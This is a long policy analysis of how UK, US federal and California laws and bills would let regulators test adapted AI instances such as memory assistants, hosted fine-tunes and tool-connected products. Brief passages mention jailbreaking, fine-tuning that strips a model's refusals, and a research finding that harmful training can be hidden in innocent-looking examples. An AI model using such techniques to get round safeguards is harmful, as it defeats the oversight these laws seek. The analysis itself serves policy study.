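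The committee also wants duties for whoever amends an AI system, as well as for its designers and users (UK Parliament, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The insurer might owe such a duty even though it used very little computing power. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, report a worry in the technology sector that a new Act could stifle innovation because AI never reaches the market in a final version. Requiring approval before release would suit the base model far better than a memory state that changes every day, which a regulator would need the right to retest.

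The superintelligence bill instead uses a definition based on capability, which applies however the system acquired it. A model that could break into networks only after a customer gave it tools could meet the definition, while the base model might not. Somebody would have to test the version with the tools to find out. The bill is unlikely to progress without government support.

### Ofcom's powers over online services

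Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires certain online services to protect users from illegal content and children from other harmful material. Under section 100 of the Act, Ofcom can send a company an information notice demanding any information it needs for this work. Ofcom can also require the company to generate new information, including by performing a test.

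A notice can also require the company to let Ofcom watch remotely, in real time, as its systems and algorithms operate or as it carries out a test or demonstration. Ofcom must give at least seven days' notice of remote viewing. A company that fails to comply can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

This comes close to an evaluation power, except that the company runs the test while Ofcom specifies and watches it. Ofcom could ask a developer to create an account for an invented 14-year-old, build up months of conversation about dieting, and show what the assistant then recommends. The instance would be built for the test but would run on the developer's real memory software.

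The main obstacle is that the Act covers services on which users share content with each other, search services and pornography sites, and was not written for chatbots. In an open letter of November 2024, Ofcom explained that it treats an AI tool that searches several websites as a search service, and chatbots that users make and share, for instance by writing instructions for a fictional character, as user-generated content. These shared chatbots are adapted versions of a model, and Ofcom's powers cover them better than they cover a private conversation with an assistant that has no search function.

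In February 2026, after a scandal over sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, the government promised to extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. In September, the human rights committee still reported a lack of clarity about chatbots, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Once the extension applies, Ofcom could ask more companies for demonstrations, but only about the harms that the Act covers. The Act would mostly not cover whether a long memory makes an assistant more useful to a hacker.

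One power in the Act does concern a real person's use of a service. To help a coroner investigate a child's death, section 101 lets Ofcom demand information about the child's use of a service, including how its algorithms led the child to particular content. For a covered assistant, this might include the child's conversations and memory entries. The user in example A is an adult, so the power would not apply to her.

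### The Information Commissioner's powers

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which applies whenever an organisation handles information about identifiable people. Under section 146 of the Data Protection Act 2018, it can issue an assessment notice, which requires an organisation to let the ICO check its compliance. ICO staff can enter premises, examine documents and equipment, watch how the organisation processes personal data and interview employees. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also allows the ICO to make an organisation commission a report from an approved expert. The maximum fine for ignoring a notice is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

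Whoever provides the model, data protection law places duties on the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and on any processor that handles the data on the controller's behalf. The ICO can send a notice to either. In example B, the insurer would normally be the controller of the past claims and the developer its processor, so the ICO could send notices to both.

The ICO has already investigated a product that resembles example C. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The ICO's provisional view was that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to users' privacy, particularly children's. It closed the case in May 2024 after Snap produced a new assessment. The investigation focused more on Snap's risk assessment than on the chatbot's behaviour.

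The two regulators could obtain quite different evidence about the three example products:

| Product | Ofcom | ICO |
|---|---|---|
| A: assistant with a year of memory | A demonstration or test with an invented user, if the Act covers the assistant | The real memory entries, and a view of how the software creates them |
| B: insurer's hosted fine-tune | Nothing, because it is an internal business tool | The claims used for training, and a view of the tool handling personal data |
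| C: budgeting assistant | Probably nothing until the duties cover all chatbots | The firm's notes on its customers, and any personal data the developer holds for it |

The ICO therefore has the broader reach and gets closer to live instances, but it may use its powers only to check compliance with data protection law. It could ask whether the budgeting assistant's notes on a customer's debts are accurate, secure and fairly used. Whether the notes also made the underlying model easier to misuse would fall outside its remit unless personal data were involved. An assessment notice also gives it no clear right to remove a copy of a fine-tuned model for testing.

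Officials from the two regulators told the human rights committee in February 2026 that their powers start with the use and deployment of AI, and that they cannot approve or refuse new products before launch, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. They emphasized their lack of money and staff more than any missing powers.

### The case for voluntary access, and the case against

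The government mainly argues that cooperation works. The minister who gave the Lords the figure of 30 models credited that number to close collaboration with developers, and said companies had used the Institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards. According to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, ministers also argue that regulating AI by its uses allows innovation while each regulator deals with risks in its own field.

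There is also an argument for keeping the Institute out of regulation. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a 2024 Tony Blair Institute paper to which staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed, proposed an independent scientific body instead. Developers may show unreleased safeguards to researchers more readily than to officials who can fine them. The Commons committee accepts much of this argument, since it would give enforcement to a separate regulator. Access need not be voluntary, however, because Parliament could give the Institute a right of access and leave penalties to another body.

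Critics reply that the companies still control the important decisions. Developers told the Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Because cooperation is voluntary, the Institute also cannot insist when it disagrees with a company's assessment. Some developers have moved towards the critics' position. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation in November 2026 that include testing, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

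A statute might not have prevented the loss of access in September, which is the critics' best evidence. The obvious way to enforce a right of access against an American company is to make it a condition of selling the model in the UK. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, so there were no British sales to block. The condition would have had more force for Claude Opus 5.5 and the new GPT-6 models, but their developers would have faced the same conflict with Washington as under the EU's Article 92.

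A statute would make more difference to adapted instances, particularly those British companies create. British courts could easily enforce it against the insurer and the budgeting firm, neither of which has made an agreement with the Institute. Public debate has focused on access to new models before release, when no customer or user has yet adapted them.

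## US federal proposals for mandatory testing

No US federal law lets an agency demand access to an AI model to test it. The government tests models by agreement with their developers, much as the UK does. Members of Congress have introduced several bills that would make testing or auditing compulsory, but none had become law by early December 2026. The Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to answer questions about AI products in use, but only for purposes such as consumer protection.

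### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does much of the government's testing. Anthropic and OpenAI first signed agreements with it in 2024 and have since updated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards.

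The agreements also provide for "post-deployment assessment", which NIST does not explain. It could mean retesting the base model after release, or testing an assistant with its memory and tools attached. CAISI concentrates on national security, so it would have most reason to examine an adapted instance if the adaptation made a model more useful for, say, cyber attacks. The agreements do not bind the insurer in example B or the budgeting firm in example C, since neither has signed one.

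President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept testing voluntary. It directs agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. On 9 September, in a letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), advocacy groups asked the president to release the framework, which the administration had still not published.

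The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. Each company promised four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports. The controls are to monitor models "during training and deployment", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

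"Deployment" is broad enough to include hosted fine-tunes and assistants with memory. But the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, so it need not test any particular version. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Microsoft did not sign, so an insurer that buys its fine-tune through Microsoft's cloud has a host outside the accord. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

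### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill covers any "advanced artificial intelligence system", defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The energy secretary could propose another definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Neither the base model in example B, assumed earlier to have been trained with 5×10²⁵ FLOP, nor the insurer's version would qualify. The insurer would have to use almost three million times as much compute in fine-tuning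 to reach the threshold. The bill would matter to the insurer only if the developer had used a larger base model, such as one trained with 2×10²⁶ FLOP.

Every covered developer would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over whatever the secretary needed to run it. The bill lists source code, training data, "model weights or other adjustable parameters", the "interface engine or other implementation", and details of the training and architecture. Testers would have to use methods that match or exceed the jailbreaking techniques (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) expected in the real world.

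To "deploy" a system means to release, sell or otherwise provide access to it outside the developer's custody, including by publishing it as open source. Nobody could deploy a covered system commercially without meeting the duties to participate and to hand over materials. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. Since providing access counts as deployment, a developer that stopped cooperating would probably have to withdraw models already on the market.

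The ban would not stop a developer from releasing a model that did badly in the tests, as long as the developer had taken part and answered the secretary's requests. The bill also does not require the tests to finish before release. Developers would get a formal report on the risks found, and within 360 days of enactment the secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight. The sponsors seem to have designed the programme mainly to gather evidence for later regulation.

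The bill doesn't mention fine-tuning. The insurer's version of a sufficiently large model would probably be a covered system, since nearly all of the compute behind it came from the original training. It is less clear that the insurer would be a covered developer. The term includes anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in commerce, but the bill doesn't define that phrase or specify whether a change is judged by compute or by behaviour.

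The secretary may not need to settle this, because the developer is certainly covered and stores the insurer's adapter. "Other adjustable parameters" describes an adapter well, so the secretary could ask the developer for the adapter. But training it would not lead to a new evaluation unless the secretary asked for one.

In example A, the consumer assistant, the bill's wording helps a regulator test memory. It defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", which covers more than the model, and the developer's memory software is arguably part of the "implementation". The department could therefore run the assistant with invented notes. A year of conversations would not make the assistant a new system that needed its own evaluation. The list of materials is not exhaustive, so the secretary could also ask for a real user's notes if they were necessary for the programme, subject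 to privacy law and constitutional limits.

The same definition could cover the budgeting firm's whole assistant, a program containing a model that may be above the threshold. The firm would then have to give the Department of Energy its code and would face the same minimum fine as the largest laboratories. Its best reply is that it did no training, which is what the threshold concerns. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting "advanced system" to models.

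As of June 2026, the bill had not advanced since it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but its duties grow with the size of the developer. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would supervise developers.

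| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Report publicly on each new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents to the government, normally within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending | Also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and hire an independent auditor each year to check compliance with it |
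| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending | Also hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

A verification organisation, a private body with a federal licence, would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, whereas the annual auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its own framework. Both would look at catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer would have to give the verification organisation timely access to the unredacted records, staff and systems that the organisation reasonably needed.

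The Under Secretary would receive each report at the same time as the developer and could ask for the supporting material. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to reproduce an earlier result or after a safety incident. Because the government could order tests but not run them, this is still an information power, though a strong one.

The verifier's access would probably allow it to examine adapted instances. In example A, it could ask for test accounts with the real memory software, and in example B, for the developer's records on how fine-tuning affects safeguards. The bill lets a developer remove personally identifiable information from the public version of a report, so its drafters seem to have expected that verifiers might see some. The budgeting firm has no duty to admit a verifier because it has trained no model.

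#### What counts as a modified model

The first of the *FRONTIER Act*'s two rules on modification sets how a model's compute is counted. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

Read literally, this might make the insurer a frontier developer, because it ordered the training of a model whose total compute, counting the original run, exceeds 10²⁶ operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) leaves out the words "the developer applies", which makes this reading a little easier. But the bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that trained a frontier model "using" that much compute, and the insurer used almost none of it. The second reading is more convincing,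 because otherwise thousands of small customers would have to publish safety reports or risk fines of up to $1 million a day.

The other rule requires a developer that makes a "substantial modification" to publish a new report with the results of any risk assessment it carried out under its framework. The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, such as enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing the weights or adding a new feature.

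This approach suits adapted instances better than the EU's one-third test. Opening a fine-tuning service or adding memory to an assistant would count if it created enough risk. One assessment could then cover the thousands of versions that customers create, without anyone having to classify each one. But an assessment at launch can only sample what customers might do later. After OpenAI's fine-tuning service had opened, for example, Davies and colleagues found a way to hide harmful training in innocent-looking examples. A verifier that learned of such a technique would have to report within seven days of deciding that the technique invalidated an earlier finding of adequate safety.

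The developer would initially decide whether a change was substantial, using a process in its own framework. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria, which could limit the developer's discretion. Nothing in the bill suggests that a growing store of notes about one user should count as a substantial change.

#### Emergency orders

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order provides otherwise, it would also cover any model made by changing the original's weights or parameters, "including by fine-tuning". An order against the base model in example B would therefore apply to the insurer's version too. The insurer would be bound even if it were not a frontier developer, because the order also binds anyone who knows of it and takes part in the restricted use.

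An order could apply to particular users, purposes or access channels. If only fine-tuned versions were dangerous, the secretary could suspend the fine-tuning service and leave the assistant in example A and the budgeting firm's product running. The measures the EU can take against a model under Article 93 seem much less targeted. Violations would carry civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

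The secretary would have difficulty getting the evidence for a final emergency order. The Commerce Department would have to apply any relevant test methods it had published before making the required finding, but the section on emergency orders doesn't give it access to the model. The department would have to rely on the verifier's work or on CAISI's voluntary agreements. The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, but it would lapse after at most 45 days.

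### Government review before release

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would come closer to creating a power to evaluate models. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release, along with information on training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber attacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

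The review would take 30 days and could be extended by another 30. MeriTalk reports that the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations to release the model, whereas the Hawley and Blumenthal bill does not make release depend on the results. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

A developer would also need a review before deploying a model after "substantial modifications". Which changes required review would depend on how the Commerce Department's regulations applied that phrase. If they followed the *FRONTIER Act*'s definition, the NSA would review a new memory feature or fine-tuning service. Reviewing each customer's version would be impractical, because the 30-day wait would be longer than most fine-tuning projects and the NSA would have thousands of versions to examine.

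The table shows how the three bills would apply to events in each example product's life cycle, assuming the base model is above the relevant threshold.

| Event | Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the developer adds memory to its assistant | Test if the secretary asks | New public report if the change needs a risk assessment | Possible NSA review |
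| A: one user's memory grows for a year | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic | Probably nothing |
| B: the developer opens a fine-tuning service | Test if the secretary asks | New public report if the change needs a risk assessment | Possible NSA review |
| B: the insurer trains its version | Adapter available on request | Nothing, unless the insurer counts as a developer | Probably nothing |
| C: the budgeting firm connects bank accounts | Unclear | Nothing | Probably nothing |

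Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The *FRONTIER Act* relies on such organisations for most of its testing, although it would license them and restrict their financial ties to the industry. Its approach has the advantage of continuing after release, so a verifier with permanent access could notice a problem in how people use an adapted model. An NSA review would end before any customer had adapted the model.

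Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that also relies on outside evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department, regularly review each covered developer and its models, and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The risk would have to be foreseeable, near-term and of the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. That seems to leave the department little room to act on a fault in a single product.

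Senate negotiators discussed a different draft in September. It would give developers a duty of care and let the commerce secretary demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models. The power to demand proof would be an information power, and it might reach adapted instances if "reasonable steps" included checking how fine-tuning and memory change a model. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles in October that include federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

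### Prospects in Congress

The FRONTIER Act has been in committee since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and the House referred Gottheimer's bill to two committees. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto whatever passes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything he thinks might hinder the industry. Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest to create openings for legislation, but considers the scope and timing of any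 law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is rewriting the *FRONTIER Act* and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add audit and disclosure duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. These duties concern work inside the laboratories, so they would add little oversight of the three example products.

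### The Federal Trade Commission's powers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, already has compulsory powers over companies that sell AI products. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Section 6(b) lets the agency order companies to answer detailed questions in writing, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. When it investigates a possible breach, it can use section 20 to demand documents, written answers, testimony and "tangible things". If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

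In September 2025 the FTC sent section 6(b) orders to seven companies that offer companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they tested and monitored the chatbots for harm before and after release, how they developed characters, and how they used personal information from conversations. These questions largely concern adapted versions, because a companion's behaviour depends on the instructions that define its character and on what it retains about the user. The companies' answers could show how behaviour changes over a long relationship, if the companies had measured it.

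In September 2026, the FTC confirmed a wider inquiry into AI laboratories, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Whatever it asks them, the FTC would have to show in any unfairness case a likely substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A deception case needs a misleading claim or omission. An exaggerated safety promise might be enough, but without one, a model's ability to help design a weapon would be hard to treat as a consumer protection matter.

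The FTC's powers also do not clearly include a right to test. The phrase "tangible things" fits a talking toy containing a chatbot better than a model running on a company's servers. FTC staff can sign up for a service and use it like any other customer, so they could build up an invented history with the assistant in example A or ask the budgeting assistant for advice.

A settlement can give the FTC more oversight of a company. FTC orders often last 20 years, and many of its privacy settlements require the company to hire an independent assessor. In its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app, the FTC made the company delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A similar order could require a company to delete an adapter or a memory store without deleting the base model, so the FTC may be better able to remedy problems with adapted instances than to examine them.

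The budgeting firm in example C is the most exposed to the FTC. Its advice to people in debt is a consumer protection matter, and the agency could demand the firm's instructions, its list of tools and records of the notes it keeps. The FTC has less power over example B because the FTC Act largely prevents it from using its section 6 powers on the business of insurance unless a congressional committee asks for a study. States do most of the supervision of how insurers handle claims. The FTC could still question the developer about its fine-tuning service.

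### Pre-emption of state laws

Several states have passed their own laws on the most advanced models. Congress could override them through pre-emption, the rule that valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and whether it should has been one of the hardest points in the negotiations. Developers that operate nationally would prefer one set of rules, while supporters of the state laws fear that a weaker federal law would replace them.

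In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration still needed Congress to override these laws. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that called for pre-empting state AI laws without creating new regulatory bodies (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act followed in June. It could pre-empt three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Senate draft of September would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

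The *FRONTIER Act*, as introduced, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The ban on auditing requirements expressly covers any state requirement to give an evaluator access to a model, its weights or its training data. If the bill passed in this form, a state could not create its own power to evaluate models for catastrophic risk, even though the federal government would not have one either.

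The word "new" might not protect state laws already in force, because the bill prohibits states from enforcing such requirements as well as adopting them. But a state could argue that an obligation its legislature imposed before the federal law took effect is not new.

States would keep more of their authority over adapted products. The bill preserves generally applicable laws, child protection rules and state rules on how companies deploy and use AI, provided these do not regulate how developers train, evaluate or release models. Its definition of a developer also excludes companies that only deploy a model. A state could therefore still regulate the budgeting firm. The insurer's position is less certain because the definition includes an entity that "trains, or owns" a model, with no minimum amount of compute. But the bill would free the insurer only from new state duties on catastrophic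 risk, which were unlikely to apply to a claims-letter tool anyway.

ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked Senate leaders in September to set a federal minimum and let states go further. They also wanted mandatory independent audits, because voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Trahan's revised bill would move towards their position by pre-empting only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Until Congress passes some version of these proposals, the state laws remain the only US statutes written specifically to oversee developers of the most advanced models.

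## California: from SB 1047 to SB 53 and the 2026 auditing laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made the developers of the largest models responsible for many altered copies of them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, and in September 2026 he signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. None of these three laws lets a state official test a model or includes SB 1047's rules on altered copies.

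### SB 1047 and the covered model derivative

SB 1047 covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Whoever did that training was the developer. A customer who fine-tuned a covered model also became a developer, but only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

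Lesser changes produced a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer remained largely responsible. The bill listed four kinds of derivative. The model assumed earlier for example B, trained with 5×10²⁵ operations, would be too small to be covered by SB 1047 or SB 53, so the table assumes that all three example products use a model trained with 2×10²⁶ operations.

| Kind of copy | Where the example products fit |
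|---|---|
| Unmodified | The base model that the developer runs for all its customers |
| Changed after training, other than by fine-tuning | A, the assistant with memory, because the bill counted access to data or tools as a change |
| Fine-tuned with up to 3×10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million | Not B, the insurer's fine-tune, which costs far too little |
| Combined with other software | A and C, the budgeting assistant, and probably B |

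SB 1047's $10 million minimum cost for fine-tuned copies is odd. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, $10 million buys 10²⁵, so the bill would have covered a fine-tuned copy only if the customer used between 10²⁵ and 3×10²⁵ operations. At that price, the insurer's training run of 1.8×10¹⁹ operations would have cost about $18. The drafters probably meant to cover every fine-tune below the upper limit. The law firm Foley described this kind of derivative by its compute limit alone.

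The insurer's version might have counted anyway. It seems to fit the fourth kind, because its adapter runs alongside an unmodified copy of the base model. No court ever had to decide the question, but a developer could have argued that the legislature dealt with fine-tuning separately, and that a copy that fails the specific condition cannot qualify under a general one.

SB 1047's limit of 3×10²⁵ operations is close to what the EU's one-third rule gives for a model at the 10²⁶ threshold. SB 1047 also specified who was responsible for copies below the limit, which the European Commission's guidelines leave unclear.

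Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to include tests of whether the model and its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would also have had to explain how the tests dealt with changes made after training. The developer could not have released a derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

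These duties did not require developers to test every customer's version. A developer could have fine-tuned the model itself in several ways, measured how well its safeguards held up, and applied the results to the whole service. Likewise, a developer that had filed a statement of compliance for a model would not have needed to file another when it first released a derivative.

Other duties applied only to derivatives "controlled by the developer". The developer had to protect these against tampering, be able to shut them down, and report safety incidents involving them within 72 hours. In example A the developer clearly controls the assistant. It probably controls the insurer's version too, unless the insurer bought it through another company's cloud. In example C the developer controls the copy of the model that answers the budgeting firm's requests, so it could cut the firm off. It could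 not shut down the firm's software or delete the firm's notes on customers.

### What an auditor and the Attorney General could have seen

From 2026, every developer of a covered model would have had to hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance. Committee amendments added this requirement, initially with a start date of 2028, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

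The bill entitled the auditor to "unredacted materials as necessary" for the audit. These would presumably have included the developer's safety test results, which it had to record in enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests. The auditor could therefore have found out whether the developer had ever tested its assistant with a year of memory, or its fine-tuning service with harmful examples. The clause did not mention access to the model itself. If an auditor had doubted a result and wanted to repeat the test, the state's Government Operations Agency, which was to write binding rules for audits, might have had to decide whether the developer must allow it.

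The state Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted protocol and audit report. Neither would normally contain a user's conversations, the insurer's claims letters or the budgeting firm's notes. This power to obtain information would still have been useful for adapted instances, because a protocol that did not cover memory would itself have been evidence of a breach.

Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train a model if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30% for a later violation. If the compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. A court could also have ordered the developer to stop.

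As users of the model, the insurer and the budgeting firm would have had no duties under the bill, because neither had done any training on that scale.

### The objections to SB 1047

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to a large system's basic functions.

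The example products support part of the second complaint. The budgeting assistant handles people's bank balances, and the insurer's version helps write to people about their claims, but the bill did not treat these uses as riskier than planning meals. The first complaint applies equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Other opponents focused on derivative models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that developers could not predict every use of their models and that the bill would punish them for other people's misuse. She and others worried most about developers who publish their weights, because those developers cannot inspect or withdraw copies on other people's computers. OpenAI also opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models.

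The bill partly addressed the concern about derivatives. Its shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled. Its general standard was reasonable care, and its definition of critical harm excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed. But the ban on risky releases covered all derivatives, so a developer that published its weights would have had to judge beforehand what others might do with them.

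How fair that was depends on what developers have to foresee. Li was right that nobody can predict every use, but developers know that light fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and they can test for it before release. Requiring them to assess known kinds of change seems reasonable, but they should not have to anticipate each customer's purpose. The bill's wording was closer to requiring the former, though developers had some reason to fear how courts would apply it after a disaster.

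### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it dropped SB 1047's requirements for safety procedures before training, annual outside audits and a shutdown capability, along with the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the penalties tied to the cost of compute. SB 53 also dropped the concept of a derivative.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, meaning broadly trained, general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Like the federal *FRONTIER Act*, it counts any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies" toward this threshold, along with the original training run. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or started training such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train it.

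The insurer used a tiny fraction of the compute and the budgeting firm trained nothing, so neither is a frontier developer. A harder case would be a company that downloads a model trained with 9×10²⁵ operations and trains it further with 2×10²⁵. The total passes the 10²⁶ threshold, so the result is arguably a frontier model, but neither the original developer nor the company that downloaded it has used that much compute itself. On that reading, the model would have no frontier developer to report on it.

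To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The developer in the examples deploys its model when it opens the assistant to consumers, offers fine-tuning to the insurer, or sells API access to the budgeting firm. Giving the model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it is not deployment, so a developer can let outside testers try a model before it publishes anything.

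A frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The basic report is short and lists such things as the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk has much the same meaning as in the *FRONTIER Act*.

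Large developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A developer could satisfy the law with a report on the base model alone, unless it had committed to more in its framework.

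Developers may redact trade secrets and material that could harm public safety or security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see that information on request, but SB 53 has no such provision.

### Who decides that a model is substantially modified

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". A large developer's framework must describe how the developer determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", so the developer both sets and applies the test. Smaller frontier developers need no framework, so they decide case by case.

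The Attorney General can seek a penalty against a large developer that does not comply with its own framework. For example, if a developer promised in its framework to issue a new report whenever it added a major feature, and then gave its assistant long-term memory without issuing one, the Attorney General could sue. But no official approves the framework beforehand, and a developer could choose a narrow test for when a new report is due, such as an increase in dangerous capability that its own evaluations have detected. Under that test, adding memory would require a new report only if the developer had evaluated the model with memory attached, which SB 53 does not expressly require.

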